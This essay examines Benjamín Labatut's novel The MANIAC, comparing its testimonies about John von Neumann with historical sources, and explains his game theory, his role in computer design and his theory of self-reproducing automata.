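# John von Neumann and the dream of thinking machines in Benjamín Labatut's The MANIAC

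## What is the von Neumann section of The MANIAC, and how is it told?

*The MANIAC* (2023) is a book by the Chilean writer Benjamín Labatut, and most of it is a fictional life of the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. Labatut tells that life through first-person accounts, which he wrote in the voices of real people who knew von Neumann. The title is the acronym of the Mathematical Analyzer, Numerical Integrator and Computer, an early computer that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory finished in 1952. Labatut uses the name for a closely related machine that von Neumann's team built in Princeton.

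Labatut was born in Rotterdam in 1980 and spent his childhood between Chile and the Netherlands. Adam Dalva reports in *Benjamín Labatut Will Not Be Profiled*, a profile for Literary Hub, that Labatut worked for almost two decades as a journalist for the FAO, the UN's food agency, and refused promotions so that he could keep writing. His reputation outside Chile rests on *When We Cease to Understand the World* (2020), a set of half-invented stories about scientists such as Fritz Haber and Werner Heisenberg, which was shortlisted for the International Booker Prize. *The MANIAC* is the first book he wrote in English. He told Publishers Weekly that he would outlaw novels if he were a dictator, and he would rather nobody called this book one, but most reviewers do.

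The book has three parts. "Paul or the Discovery of the Irrational" is a short third-person account of the Austrian physicist Paul Ehrenfest, who despaired at the new quantum physics and the rise of the Nazis, and in 1933 shot his disabled son and then himself. "John or the Mad Dreams of Reason", the central section, is about von Neumann. "Lee or the Delusions of Artificial Intelligence" returns to the third person to describe a 2016 match at the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one. The publisher, Penguin Random House, ties the match to von Neumann's most ambitious unfinished project, a machine that could reproduce itself and evolve beyond human control.

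Von Neumann (1903–1957) grew up in a prosperous Jewish family in Budapest. He earned a degree in chemical engineering to satisfy his father and a doctorate in mathematics for himself. In 1933 he became one of the first professors at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, co-wrote the founding book of game theory, led the building of the Institute's computer and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission from 1955. He died of cancer at 53.

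### Who speaks, and about what

The central section opens in Labatut's own voice. Dispatches' *Prisoners of Logic* describes a dozen-page introduction in italic fragments, which starts by calling von Neumann the smartest human being of the 20th century. The testimonies follow in three parts, with each chapter in the voice of one witness.

"The Limits of Logic" runs from von Neumann's childhood to his early work in mathematics. The speakers are Eugene Wigner, a boyhood friend who later won the Nobel Prize in physics; von Neumann's mother, Margit Kann; his brother Nicholas; his first wife, Mariette Kövesi; and three older Hungarians, the mathematicians George Pólya and Gábor Szegő and the engineer Theodore von Kármán. The part culminates when von Neumann joins the effort to base all of mathematics on axioms free of contradiction, and the logician Kurt Gödel shows that it cannot succeed.

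In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", the physicist Richard Feynman describes Los Alamos and the bomb. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author, discusses game theory and its use in nuclear strategy, and the engineer Julian Bigelow covers the computer.

"Ghosts in the Machine" begins with the biologist Sydney Brenner discussing von Neumann's theory of machines that copy themselves. Nils Aall Barricelli, who tried to breed digital organisms on the Princeton computer, gives his side of a quarrel with von Neumann. Four narrators describe von Neumann's last illness: his second wife, Klára Dán, one of the first computer programmers; his daughter, Marina; his military attaché, Vincent Ford; and Wigner again.

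That makes fifteen speakers. Dalva counts fourteen and puts the section at 238 pages, nearly two thirds of the book. Wigner gets the most space.

Von Neumann never narrates. The closest he comes is a farewell letter to Wigner. As the reviewer in The Stinging Fly points out, Labatut made the letter from von Neumann's 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?"

Labatut has given two reasons for this silence, and they are in tension. The first is fairness. He told Publishers Weekly that no single perspective "could do justice" to such a life, and he told Dalva that a single narrator "has too much authority". The second is dramatic effect. "Monsters lose their power if you see them up close," he told Publishers Weekly, and he nodded when the interviewer asked whether von Neumann works in the book like the shark in *Jaws*. Using many speakers serves fairness by weakening the hold of any one account,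 but it also serves the drama by keeping von Neumann huge and far away. That distance already expresses a strong opinion about him, which the introduction presents before the first witness begins.

### What Labatut does with a source

Labatut got the idea for the book from George Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral*, a history of the Princeton computer and the people around it. The blog post *Factual fiction?* (2025) goes through the sources he names at the end of the book: biographies, memoirs, journal articles, documentary films and YouTube recordings. It also traces the form of his part titles, a first name followed by "or" and a phrase, to the German writer W. G. Sebald, who called a chapter on the young Stendhal "Beyle, or Love is a Madness Most Discreet". Sebald also mixed real documents with invention and included photographs, as Labatut does here.

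In the acknowledgements, Labatut calls The MANIAC "a work of fiction based on fact". Adam Fales, writing in Full Stop, notes that the previous book had "real events" in place of "fact", which is a wider word because many facts are not events. In an August 2023 interview, Labatut said that all the science in his books is true, but also that everything a writer writes is fiction. The second claim is too broad to be much use, since it would make even a careful biography fiction, and readers still cannot tell which sentences somebody really spoke.

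Labatut gives the novel's Wigner a speech that also appears in the real Wigner's memoir, which he told to the writer Andrew Szanton. In the memoir, Wigner lists the great physicists he knew: Planck, von Laue, Heisenberg, his brother-in-law Dirac, and his friends Szilard, Teller and Einstein. He says none of them had a mind as quick and acute as von Neumann's, and that when he said so in front of them, nobody disagreed. Goodreads' *The Recollections Of Eugene P. Wigner Quotes* includes the passage. Marginal Revolution's *The Maniac* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes the novel's version, which is almost word for word the same, with the same names in the same order and the same closing point that no one ever disputed it.

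Labatut added a confession before the speech, in which Wigner wonders whether a lifetime near von Neumann gave him the "horrific inferiority complex" that even the Nobel Prize did not cure. Nothing in the memoir's passage corresponds to this. Labatut also added a new last line, "Only he was fully awake," which states as fact what Wigner elsewhere called an impression. According to Bhattacharya (2021) in *The man from the future*, Wigner said he "always had the impression" of this whenever he talked with von Neumann.

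The third and most important change is a cut. In his memoir, the real Wigner goes on to say that Einstein's understanding was deeper than von Neumann's, that Einstein's mind was more penetrating and more original, and that von Neumann, for all his brilliance, never produced anything as original as relativity. The novel replaces this passage with the line about being awake. As a result, Wigner's comparison of von Neumann's speed with Einstein's depth becomes a ranking with von Neumann alone at the top.

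The blog post *Factual fiction?* gives a second example, von Neumann's explanation of why Hungary produced so many great scientists in so short a time. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled the explanation, and William Poundstone printed it in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Labatut gives the recollection to Wigner and keeps its most striking ideas, which are a pressure on the whole society, a feeling of extreme insecurity, and the need to produce the unusual or face extinction. *Factual fiction?* treats this as little more than rewording and a change of speaker, but Labatut also changed how the answer begins. In Ulam's account, von Neumann attributed the phenomenon to a "coincidence of some cultural factors" that he could not make precise, while in Labatut's version he denies that it was chance and calls the cause "something stranger and more fundamental". Two passages are a small sample of a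 238-page section, but in both Labatut kept the memorable words and dropped the caution.

The comparison between von Neumann and a machine predates the novel. In his memoir, Wigner calls von Neumann's mind "a perfect instrument" with gears that mesh to a thousandth of an inch, in a sentence quoted in The New York Review of Books. Wigner is praising its precision, but the novel's Szegő uses the same comparison as an accusation, describing "a sinister, machinelike intelligence" without the restraints that bind other people.

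### Do the voices differ?

Critics disagree about whether the fifteen witnesses have distinct voices. In *The MANIAC*, a review for the online magazine 4Columns, Frere-Jones (2023) writes that Feynman has his own clipped cadence but everyone else speaks in Labatut's usual long run-on sentences. He also wishes the book had more scenes and dialogue, since almost everything is told through description.

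The reviewer in Dispatches is kinder, finding Feynman chatty and irreverent, Szegő the religious conscience of the book, and Klára Dán the best of them all, a wife who locks her husband out of his study and threatens to set fire to his papers. But Wigner, the reviewer says, "often lapses into sounding just like Labatut". *The Truthful Distortions of 'The MANIAC'* (2024), in The Millions, counts Wigner among the successes, as lucid and humane, but finds other speakers mannered. Kármán sounds like the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, Morgenstern like Sebald, and Barricelli like Edgar Allan Poe.

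All three like Feynman, probably because he told his own stories well and so gave Labatut a voice to start from. Marginal Revolution picks out his account of watching the first atomic test without goggles, which the novel retells even more vividly than he did. The essayist in The New York Review of Books remarks that Wigner's memoir lacks the poetry of his testimony in the novel, so whatever is lyrical in the novel's Wigner has to come from Labatut. Whether readers find this Wigner eloquent or hear the author instead depends on whether they enjoy Labatut's own prose.

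The closest Labatut has come to a reply is to describe the work he put in. He told Dalva that he walked around for a couple of years listening to these people, that he cut 200 pages from the book, and that self-expression "doesn't come into it at all". He plausibly did the work, but that does not answer the complaint. If the fifteen narrators sound alike, they amount to a single narrator with too much authority, and the argument from fairness fails. The argument from effect still holds, because a monster can stay at a distance even if the people describing him sound alike.

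The witnesses' similar opinions are a bigger problem than their similar styles. Barbour, in *Nuclear bombs, AI and the madness of reason*, finds that they all have the same basic impression of von Neumann, as a baffling genius whose powers seemed to put him beyond good and evil. Mansilla (2024), in *Reseña del libro*, likens the witnesses to the blind men who each touch a different part of the elephant, but the point of that parable is that the men disagree.

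The reviewer in The Stinging Fly defends the book against the charge of worship by citing Klára Dán, who calls her husband cruel and says he kept an exact tally of every slight. Her criticism is real, but it also adds to the legend, because in the same speech the tally lasts thanks to "that awful memory of his" and he picks her apart as if she were one of his mathematical deductions. Fales makes a better case for the form, arguing that it never pretends to know von Neumann from the inside. He considers the voices "the closest we can come" to the man.

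### Speaking for the dead

The essayist in The New York Review of Books admires the writing but is uneasy about the method, because speaking through the dead, especially in the form of testimony, raises questions of artistic responsibility. Knowing the real memoir, the essayist also began to doubt the reflections and lost the thread while trying to work out who had said what. The same essay mentions Louisa Hall's novel *Trinity* (2018), which surrounds J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran Los Alamos, with witnesses in much the same way. Hall's witnesses are fictional, so she cannot misquote them, but Labatut's have real names, which give them much of their force.

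In an interview that The Millions quotes, Labatut said a writer has to be willing to "pervert and distort" the raw materials to reach a kind of truth that only fiction has. He told Dalva that one late, wholly invented sequence was an exercise in "apocryphalism," in which he gets as close to reality as he can, then steps back and asks what did not happen but should have. His inventions are boldest around von Neumann's deathbed. Labatut can fairly say that he hid none of this, since the acknowledgements call the book fiction and name the sources.

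This defence works only if readers keep the label in mind at every line, and some don't. In *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Josh Trapani quotes the label. He then writes that von Neumann, in his 1955 essay, urged readers to see technology as part of humanity, as "the web is part of the spider". The reviewer in The Millions, who compared the two texts, says that these words are not von Neumann's own but come from Labatut's reworking. A general notice at the back of a book cannot prevent this kind of mistake, which here was made by a careful reader in a science policy journal and gave the review its headline.

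One of the fifteen, the economist Marina von Neumann Whitman, was still alive at 88 when Dalva telephoned her, and she had read the book. She did not feel that it had done violence to her father, and she found it uncanny that Labatut knew about a piece of graph paper she had carried in her pocket as a girl, which her own memoir leaves out. Labatut told Dalva that specific details of that kind are "usually absolutely real". Whitman said she had to sort out what was based on reality from what was not, and she objected to the word "hubby" in her testimony, saying she would never have called anyone that.

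## How does the novel show his genius, the bomb, game theory and the computer?

Labatut presents von Neumann's life as a chain of causes. As a boy in Budapest, von Neumann studies a loom that runs on punched cards and sees the future in it. As a young man, he looks for a basis for mathematics that is free of contradiction. Gödel ends that hope, and von Neumann turns to bombs, games of strategy and computers. Good evidence supports several of these steps, but the evidence is weakest for the one the story most depends on, that Gödel's theorem made von Neumann dangerous.

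### The loom and the prodigy

In the novel, John von Neumann's brother Nicholas remembers their father, a banker, bringing home an automatic loom. The Jacquard loom, a French design of about 1804, weaves patterns set by a chain of stiff cards. A hook lifts a thread only where a card has a hole, so the same machine can weave a new pattern with a new set of cards. The young John takes the loom apart. *True Enough*, in the Cleveland Review of Books, quotes Nicholas as saying that John suffered "a vague yet intense foreshadowing of the future".

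The real Nicholas offered much less. According to *metaphysical & metaphorical musings* (2011), a blog that draws on Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he speculated that his brother's use of punched cards went back to childhood conversations about a loom factory that their father's bank financed. The blog's account includes no loom in the house and no premonition. Von Neumann's work at Los Alamos is a simpler explanation. He did his bomb calculations there on IBM punched-card tabulating machines, and The New York Review of Books traces his ambition to build a computer to that experience.

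The legends about von Neumann's childhood have grown in much the same way. In *John von Neumann Shot Lightning From His Arse*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel traces several of them to their origins. One of the best known is that von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at six. Hoel followed it from Wikipedia to a popular 2007 book that gives no source, and he thinks its author misremembered a line in Norman Macrae's biography. Macrae was writing about an adult multiplying numbers, and he called that story half wrong.

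The story of von Neumann's perfect recall comes from Herman Goldstine, who worked with him on the computer. Goldstine asked him how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins, and von Neumann recited it for ten minutes or more. But Macrae reports that von Neumann had deliberately memorized those pages to improve his English. Remembering them decades later was still impressive, but much less so than remembering every book he had read.

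Another correction concerns Szegő, one of the novel's witnesses. His wife said that he came home from meeting the young von Neumann with tears in his eyes. Macrae writes that Szegő coached von Neumann in 1915–16, when the boy was about twelve. Hoel found that Szegő was away in the cavalry then, so von Neumann would have been fifteen or sixteen when they met. By that age, von Neumann had studied for years with a private mathematics tutor, Michael Fekete.

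Hoel argues against people who treat von Neumann as proof that genius is genetic, but he goes too far in attributing von Neumann's achievements mostly to a perfect education. Other boys from rich Budapest families also had governesses and famous teachers, and Wigner, who went to the same school, never thought himself von Neumann's equal. Some of the novel's odd details have a basis in fact. Labatut's von Neumann takes two books to the bathroom in case he finishes the first. The real Marina recalled her mother half joking that she had divorced him over the hours he spent there with a German encyclopedia.

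### Gödel and the man "set free"

In the 1920s von Neumann joined the German mathematician David Hilbert's project to derive all of mathematics from fixed axioms and then prove, by elementary means, that those axioms could never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's two incompleteness theorems apply to any system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check. If such a system is free of contradiction, it contains statements that can't be proved or disproved within it, and its freedom from contradiction can't be proved within it either. Neither theorem shows that mathematics contradicts itself, although Barbour writes that Gödel put an inconsistency at its foundation.

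Dyson describes what happened next in *An Artificially Created Universe*, an excerpt from *Turing's Cathedral*. Gödel announced his first result at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, and von Neumann saw at once what it meant. On 30 November he wrote to Gödel that he had gone further and shown that the consistency of mathematics is unprovable. Gödel replied that he had already done this. Von Neumann was disappointed, according to his friend Stanislaw Ulam, and never worked on the foundations of mathematics again. Dyson writes that Gödel steered him from pure logic towards applied logic.

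Labatut has good support for the blow and for the retreat from logic, but his Wigner goes further. In the passage that Falltide's *Beyond the Limits of Human Reason* quotes, Wigner says von Neumann abandons his "juvenile faith in mathematics", becomes more effective and more dangerous, and is "in a very real sense, set free". Falltide quotes Wigner as being afraid "of him" from then on, while Cleveland Review of Books has "for him", which would make this more a friend's worry than an accusation.

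The dates don't fit a conversion at Königsberg, because von Neumann published his founding paper on games two years earlier, in 1928. He had been studying the mathematics of poker since the mid-1920s, according to *El dilema del prisionero*, the Spanish edition of Poundstone's book (1995). He also didn't lose faith in mathematics, and spent much of the 1930s on very pure work in ergodic theory, operator algebras and continuous geometry.

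Von Neumann did write about a great disillusionment, but it was political. In a 1949 letter to Klára Dán, quoted in *Brilliant polymath, troubled person* (Robinson, 2021), he attributed his dislike of Europe to his "total disillusionment with human decency between 1933 and September 1938", the years from Hitler's rise to the Munich agreement. Labatut includes the Nazis in the novel, but they explain von Neumann's war work better than Gödel does.

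### The bomb, according to two Feynmans

Von Neumann went to Los Alamos as a consultant because he understood shock waves, the sudden jumps in pressure that explosions send out. The plutonium bomb depended on shock waves from a surrounding layer of ordinary explosive to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. But an explosion that starts at a point spreads outwards in a bulge, and several bulges meeting would squash the ball out of shape. An explosive lens avoids this by combining fast and slow explosives so that the wave emerges curving inwards, much as a glass lens focuses light.

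The physicist Seth Neddermeyer was already testing implosion before von Neumann arrived, and another physicist, James Tuck, suggested the lenses. Von Neumann showed how much more powerful implosion could be and worked on the mathematics of the lens design, though reviewers tend to credit him with the whole invention. The Hiroshima bomb, which used uranium, had no lenses.

In an extract in Goodreads' *The Maniac Quotes*, Labatut's Feynman also says that von Neumann persuaded the committee on targets to detonate the bombs in the air and calculated the best height himself, six hundred metres. Feynman adds that this is "exactly how high our bombs were" over Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

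The real von Neumann sat on that committee and worked on the blast. The novel's physics is also right. When a bomb goes off above the ground, its shock wave bounces off the surface, catches up with the wave still arriving and merges with it into a stronger front, which flattens buildings over a wider area. The word "exactly" is Labatut's, though. The best height depends on the size of the explosion, so the committee considered a range of heights for different yields. The Hiroshima bomb burst at about 600 metres and the Nagasaki bomb at about 500.

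None of this comes from *Los Alamos From Below*, the 1975 lecture in which the real Feynman told his war stories. He mentions neither lenses nor burst heights there. He remembers Sunday walks in the canyons with von Neumann and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, and von Neumann's advice "that you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in". He told the story again for a 1994 book, excerpted in Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2014). In that version, Bethe is worrying about a social problem and von Neumann says he feels no responsibility for such things.

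The advice is therefore well attested, though only by Feynman, long afterwards. Labatut turns Feynman's summary into von Neumann's own speech, which changes the tone. Cleveland Review of Books reads the line in the novel as an admission of guilt, whereas Feynman recalled the advice with gratitude and said it had made him "a very happy man ever since".

The novel's account of the first bomb test also comes from the lecture. Feynman watched from twenty miles away behind a truck's windscreen, because glass stops ultraviolet light. He ducked at the flash, saw a purple patch on the floor and looked up again. In the novel he then says it was as if the bombs "had a will of their own". *The Creeping Techno-Horror of “The MANIAC”* (Nautilus, 2023) looked for evidence that Feynman ever said this and found none.

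Labatut's Feynman blames the bombs, but in the lecture the real Feynman blames people, himself included. He recalls finding his colleague Bob Wilson moping after the test while everyone else celebrated, and explains that the rest of them had worked so hard, with such pleasure, that "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop". Back in New York he pictured the blast radius over the streets and thought it useless to build bridges, though thirty years later he was glad to have been wrong.

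Another speech that sounds like Labatut's invention is genuine. Klára Dán recorded in her unfinished memoir that von Neumann said he and his colleagues were creating "a monster whose influence is going to change history". She dated the remark to early 1945, some months before the test.

### What the minimax theorem proves

In the novel, von Neumann's first wife, Mariette, recalls his childhood war games, which he always won because calculation decided them. As an adult, he asked whether a best way to play exists, and in a 1928 paper he answered that question for two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of choices.

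Every such game has a value, v. One player can guarantee winning at least v on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can guarantee losing no more than v on average. To get there the players may have to mix their choices at random in fixed proportions. If E(p, q) is the first player's average winnings when the two use mixtures p and q, the theorem reads:

max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q) = v

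In a small example, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The column player then pays the row player the amount shown. If the number is negative, the row player pays instead.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 3 | −1 |
| **Second row** | −2 | 1 |

A row player who always chooses the first row will lose 1 every time, because the column player will respond with the second column. Always choosing the second row is worse, since it loses 2. If the column player must also stick to one column, the second is best, though it may lose 1. This leaves a gap between −1, the most the row player can guarantee, and 1, the lowest limit the column player can put on the row player's winnings. The players can close that gap by mixing their choices at random.

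Suppose the row player uses the first row a fraction p of the time. The average is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, against the first column, and −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, against the second. Raising p increases the first average and lowers the second, so the guaranteed amount is highest where they are equal. That happens at p = 3/7, where both averages are 1/7.

The column player's calculation works the same way. A column player who uses the first column a fraction q of the time loses an average of 4q − 1 against the first row and 1 − 3q against the second. These are equal at q = 2/7, where the average loss is again 1/7, the value of the game. Either player could announce the proportions beforehand without being worse off, as long as each individual choice stayed unpredictable. Bluffing in poker makes sense for the same reason. Poundstone says poker fascinated von Neumann, although he played it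 rather badly.

Labatut's Morgenstern points out that von Neumann proved the theorem "only for two players with diametrically opposing goals". He is less reliable when he adds that it presupposes perfectly rational players with total recall. In the game above, the row player averages 1/7 however the opponent chooses columns. The row player does need the right numbers in the table, which nobody has in a war.

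### Nuclear strategy

Mutual assured destruction is the idea that neither of two nuclear powers will attack if each can destroy the other even after being hit first. It relies on an outcome that both sides dread, which a zero-sum game cannot have because whatever hurts one player helps the other by the same amount. If peace is worth 0 to each side and nuclear war −100 to each, the totals are 0 and −200, so the game is not zero-sum and the minimax theorem does not apply.

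In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that games of this wider kind also have equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. But a game can have several equilibria with very different results, and Nash's proof doesn't show which one the players will reach.

Von Neumann is on record as recommending preventive war against the Soviet Union, which means attacking before the enemy can hit back. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he remarked. If the plan was for five o'clock, he asked, why not one? Barbour nevertheless writes that he used game theory to justify mutual assured destruction, and Cleveland Review of Books also credits him with the idea. Mutual assured destruction is close to the opposite of preventive war, because it depends on both sides keeping the power to hit back.

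*Life* magazine printed the remark in February 1957, in an obituary by the journalist Clay Blair, who dated it to 1950. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of Poundstone's book, wrongly says that *Life* quoted it in 1950. Blair was reporting the remark years later, but it fits what else people knew of von Neumann's views. Dunbar (2023), in *The Man for Whom Everything Was a Game*, says he wanted to drop a hydrogen bomb, which no country had in 1950.

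Von Neumann was not alone in arguing this way. Poundstone describes how Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted a world government under American leadership. Russell said his argument was as inexorable as a mathematical proof. Both men thought they were being logical, and both disliked the Soviet Union. Labatut's Klára calls her husband's answer "so utterly rational that it bordered on the psychopathic", which accepts his own view of himself as rational. But his answer does not depend on the minimax theorem, and its logic is only as sound as the assumption that war was coming anyway.

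Others developed the doctrine of mutual assured destruction after von Neumann died in 1957. The defence secretary Robert McNamara made "assured destruction" the official measure of American forces in the 1960s, and the strategist Donald Brennan, who disliked the policy, added the word "mutual". The real Morgenstern came closer to the doctrine than von Neumann did, arguing in 1959 that America would be safer if the Soviet Union also had forces that could survive a first strike. Von Neumann contributed to deterrence mainly through its weapons, since from 1953 he led the committee that urged the Air Force to develop long-range missiles faster.

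### One name, two computers

ENIAC, an electronic computer that John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built for the US Army in Philadelphia, could add 5,000 numbers a second. But operators had to set switches and connect thousands of cables for each new problem, which Physics and History's *Computer Science and the New Super* (2020) says took hours to days. A stored-program computer removes this delay by keeping its instructions in the same fast memory as its numbers, and in the same code, so users can give it a new job by loading new contents into the memory.

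As Dyson describes it, the IAS machine's memory had 1,024 numbered locations of 40 binary digits each, or about five kilobytes. An instruction took up 20 digits, ten for an operation such as "add" and ten for the address of the number to use. The machine fetched the instruction, fetched the number at that address, carried out the operation and went on to the next instruction. Because an instruction was a string of digits, a program could do arithmetic on it. Adding 1 to the address made the same instruction work on the next number in a list, so a few lines of code could process a thousand numbers.

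Von Neumann did not come up with the stored program alone. Eckert and Mauchly had been planning EDVAC, the successor to ENIAC, and shared their ideas with him. He wrote them up in more abstract terms in 1945, and Goldstine sent out the report with only von Neumann's name on it. In a letter that Hoel quotes, Mauchly complained that von Neumann had rephrased their logic but "it was still the SAME logic". IEEE Computer Society's *John Louis Von Neumann* calls him the "synthesizer, and promoter" of the stored program, which seems fair.

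The name MANIAC also causes confusion because it has been used for two machines. Von Neumann's team began the Princeton machine in June 1946, had it partly working in autumn 1950 and dedicated it on 10 June 1952, according to Computer History Wiki's *IAS computer*. It had no formal name, but it is called MANIAC in some documents of the time and in *Turing's Cathedral*, Sullivan's (2012) review of Dyson's book, so Labatut's usage has precedent. Nicholas Metropolis led the construction of the Los Alamos MANIAC, a separate machine on the same design that first ran successfully in March 1952. Nautilus places its construction in the Manhattan Project, several years too early.

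At least four machines worked on the hydrogen bomb:

- ENIAC ran a much simplified version of the problem for Los Alamos in the winter of 1945–46. The results looked encouraging, but by 1950 Ulam and a colleague had shown by hand that the design would probably not ignite.
- An IBM calculator in New York tested a new design in 1951. The young physicist Ken Ford took the train from Princeton in the evening, worked through the night and returned with the results, as Physics and History's *The New Super* (2020) recounts.
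- The IAS machine ran a large thermonuclear calculation for Los Alamos in the summer of 1951. Bigelow later recalled that it went on day and night for about sixty days.
- The Los Alamos MANIAC made more detailed calculations from spring 1952. Computer History Museum's *Establishing a Pattern* credits it with the work for Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb test, which took place on 1 November 1952.

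In the novel, as Falltide retells it, the MANIAC runs for two months without stopping, works through more than a million punched cards and outputs a single "YES". Mike explodes the following year. The two months and the date fit the Princeton machine and rule out the one at Los Alamos, but the million cards fit ENIAC, which used about that many in its first run. Labatut seems to have merged the Princeton and ENIAC jobs. The single "YES" also leaves out that ENIAC's encouraging result was wrong and that people had to find a different design.

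The historian Dyson wrote that von Neumann's desire for a computer accelerated the race for the hydrogen bomb, and that the race in turn accelerated the push to build the computer. In Labatut's best line about the computer, one of his witnesses says almost the same thing in almost the same words.

### A genius and his sidekicks

In *Benjamin Labatut, The MANIAC*, a review for a history of science journal, the historian Alma Steingart admires how clearly Labatut explains difficult ideas. But she objects that he treats the other people who worked on them as "sidekicks tasked with highlighting von Neumann’s brilliance" when they should be partners in shared work. Historians have spent decades showing how much science depends on collaboration, and to her this von Neumann seems to live outside time and place.

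Klára Dán and Julian Bigelow are the best answer to Steingart's complaint about who did the work. Dispatches says that Klára does the most to expose the scientists "as people, not gods", and describes her walking the Institute's woods with a rifle, reflecting that such self-absorbed men would be easy prey. That scene makes the fictional von Neumann less imposing, but the real Klára's programming is a stronger answer to Steingart. Ulam had proposed using the Monte Carlo method to study chain reactions, by simulating many random histories of single neutrons and counting the results. In 1948 Klára wrote code for the simulations that ENIAC ran for Los Alamos.

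Bigelow's testimony addresses the objection more directly, since he was the Princeton project's chief engineer. Dyson reports that Bigelow and about a dozen young colleagues built the machine in under five years for less than a million dollars. But the fifteen witnesses do not include Eckert, Mauchly, Ulam or Metropolis, each of whom could have disputed von Neumann's share of the credit.

The real Feynman gave others generous credit for shared work. He told his audience in 1975 how a room of women with desk calculators, each doing one step and passing a card along, had tested the bomb calculations before the IBM machines arrived. The young soldiers who then ran the machines did not know what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in the next three months.

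## What are the novel's self-reproducing machines, and how close are they to von Neumann's own?

"Ghosts in the Machine", the last part of the novel's central section, is about machines that copy themselves and evolve. Von Neumann worked on a theory of such machines from the late 1940s. He presented it in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, and again in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Labatut took a good deal from this work, including von Neumann's word "explosive", but he seems to have invented the machines that swarm and compete with people.

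The novel also gives the project a darker purpose, explaining in a passage quoted in Nautilus that "something had to survive the bombs". Gabrielle Giannone's review quotes the novel's von Neumann telling Barricelli that cavemen created the gods and that he sees no reason "why we shouldn't do the same".

The real von Neumann studied self-reproducing machines for engineering reasons. In the Illinois lectures he compared ENIAC's roughly 20,000 vacuum tubes with the brain's ten billion neurons, and asked what natural machinery had that artificial machinery lacked. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get automata complex enough to solve hard practical problems. Ferrarini (2025), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automaton*, also says the work came from his wish for better computers, but argues that self-reproduction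 was in some ways a detour from that goal.

### How a machine can build itself

Von Neumann began with two claims that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first, drawn from factories, is that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, because it has to contain a complete description of the product as well as the equipment to carry the description out. Complexity should therefore fall with every generation. The second, drawn from living things, is that organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over long periods simple ancestors have had much more complicated descendants.

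To study self-reproduction, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of loose parts. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* explains that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, such as switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and tools that join or cut. He warned that the choice of parts could ruin the exercise. If the parts were as capable as whole organisms, there would be nothing left to explain, and if they were single atoms, the theorist would get lost in physics. He left fuel and energy for later.

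The machine has three units, and φ(X) stands for a coded description of any machine X:

- A, the constructor, reads φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts.
- B, the copier, makes a duplicate of φ(X).
- C, the controller, runs A and B in turn, puts the duplicate into the new X and releases it.

None of these units can reproduce by itself. If an operator gives them the description of a lathe, they produce a lathe with a description attached, and the lathe can't do anything with it. But the operator can also give them the description of A + B + C. A then builds a second A + B + C, B copies the description, and C puts the copy into the new machine:

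(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The machine uses its description twice. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. Without B, the description would also have to include instructions for building the description itself, so it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. With B, φ(A + B + C) only has to describe the three units.

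A sentence can reproduce itself in the same way: Print two copies of the following, the second in quotes: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotes:". Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole line. The same words serve as a command outside the quotation marks and only as material to copy inside them.

Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect another machine and copy it directly. He thought this would be harder, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and the copier would struggle to keep track of which ones it had already listed. He made the machine's description a chain of girders, with a side piece for each 1 and none for each 0, so a copier could work along it.

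Von Neumann expected listeners to suspect a circular argument, since the machine's description seems to depend on the machine and the machine on its description. He answered that he had first defined A, B and C so that they worked for any X, and had chosen A + B + C as the X only afterwards.

The Illinois version has a small flaw. A and B both use up the description they are given. B makes two copies, A uses up one building the offspring, and the offspring takes the other, so the parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again. Arthur Burks, the colleague who edited the lectures, pointed out that if B made three copies, both machines would be complete. The Hixon version avoids the problem because A keeps its description.

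The design also allows for inheritance. Suppose the description includes an extra device D, which the machine builds along with each copy of itself. A random error in the description of D gives the offspring a different device, D′. The offspring can still reproduce, and because it copies the altered description, its own offspring have D′ too. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. Von Neumann used heritable mutation to distinguish real self-reproduction from the growth of crystals, which also make more of themselves.

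### The grid with 29 states

Ulam suggested replacing the floating parts with a grid, which would be easier to handle mathematically. Von Neumann chose an endless plane of square cells. Every cell follows the same rules and is in one of 29 states. Its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Nothing moves on the grid, so a "machine" is a pattern of cell states.

One of the states is blank. Sixteen carry signals in one of four directions, four combine and split signals, and eight are stages that a blank cell passes through as it changes into another state. The machine builds by extending an arm across the grid and sending pulses along it, which turn the blank cells at the tip into the states given in the description.

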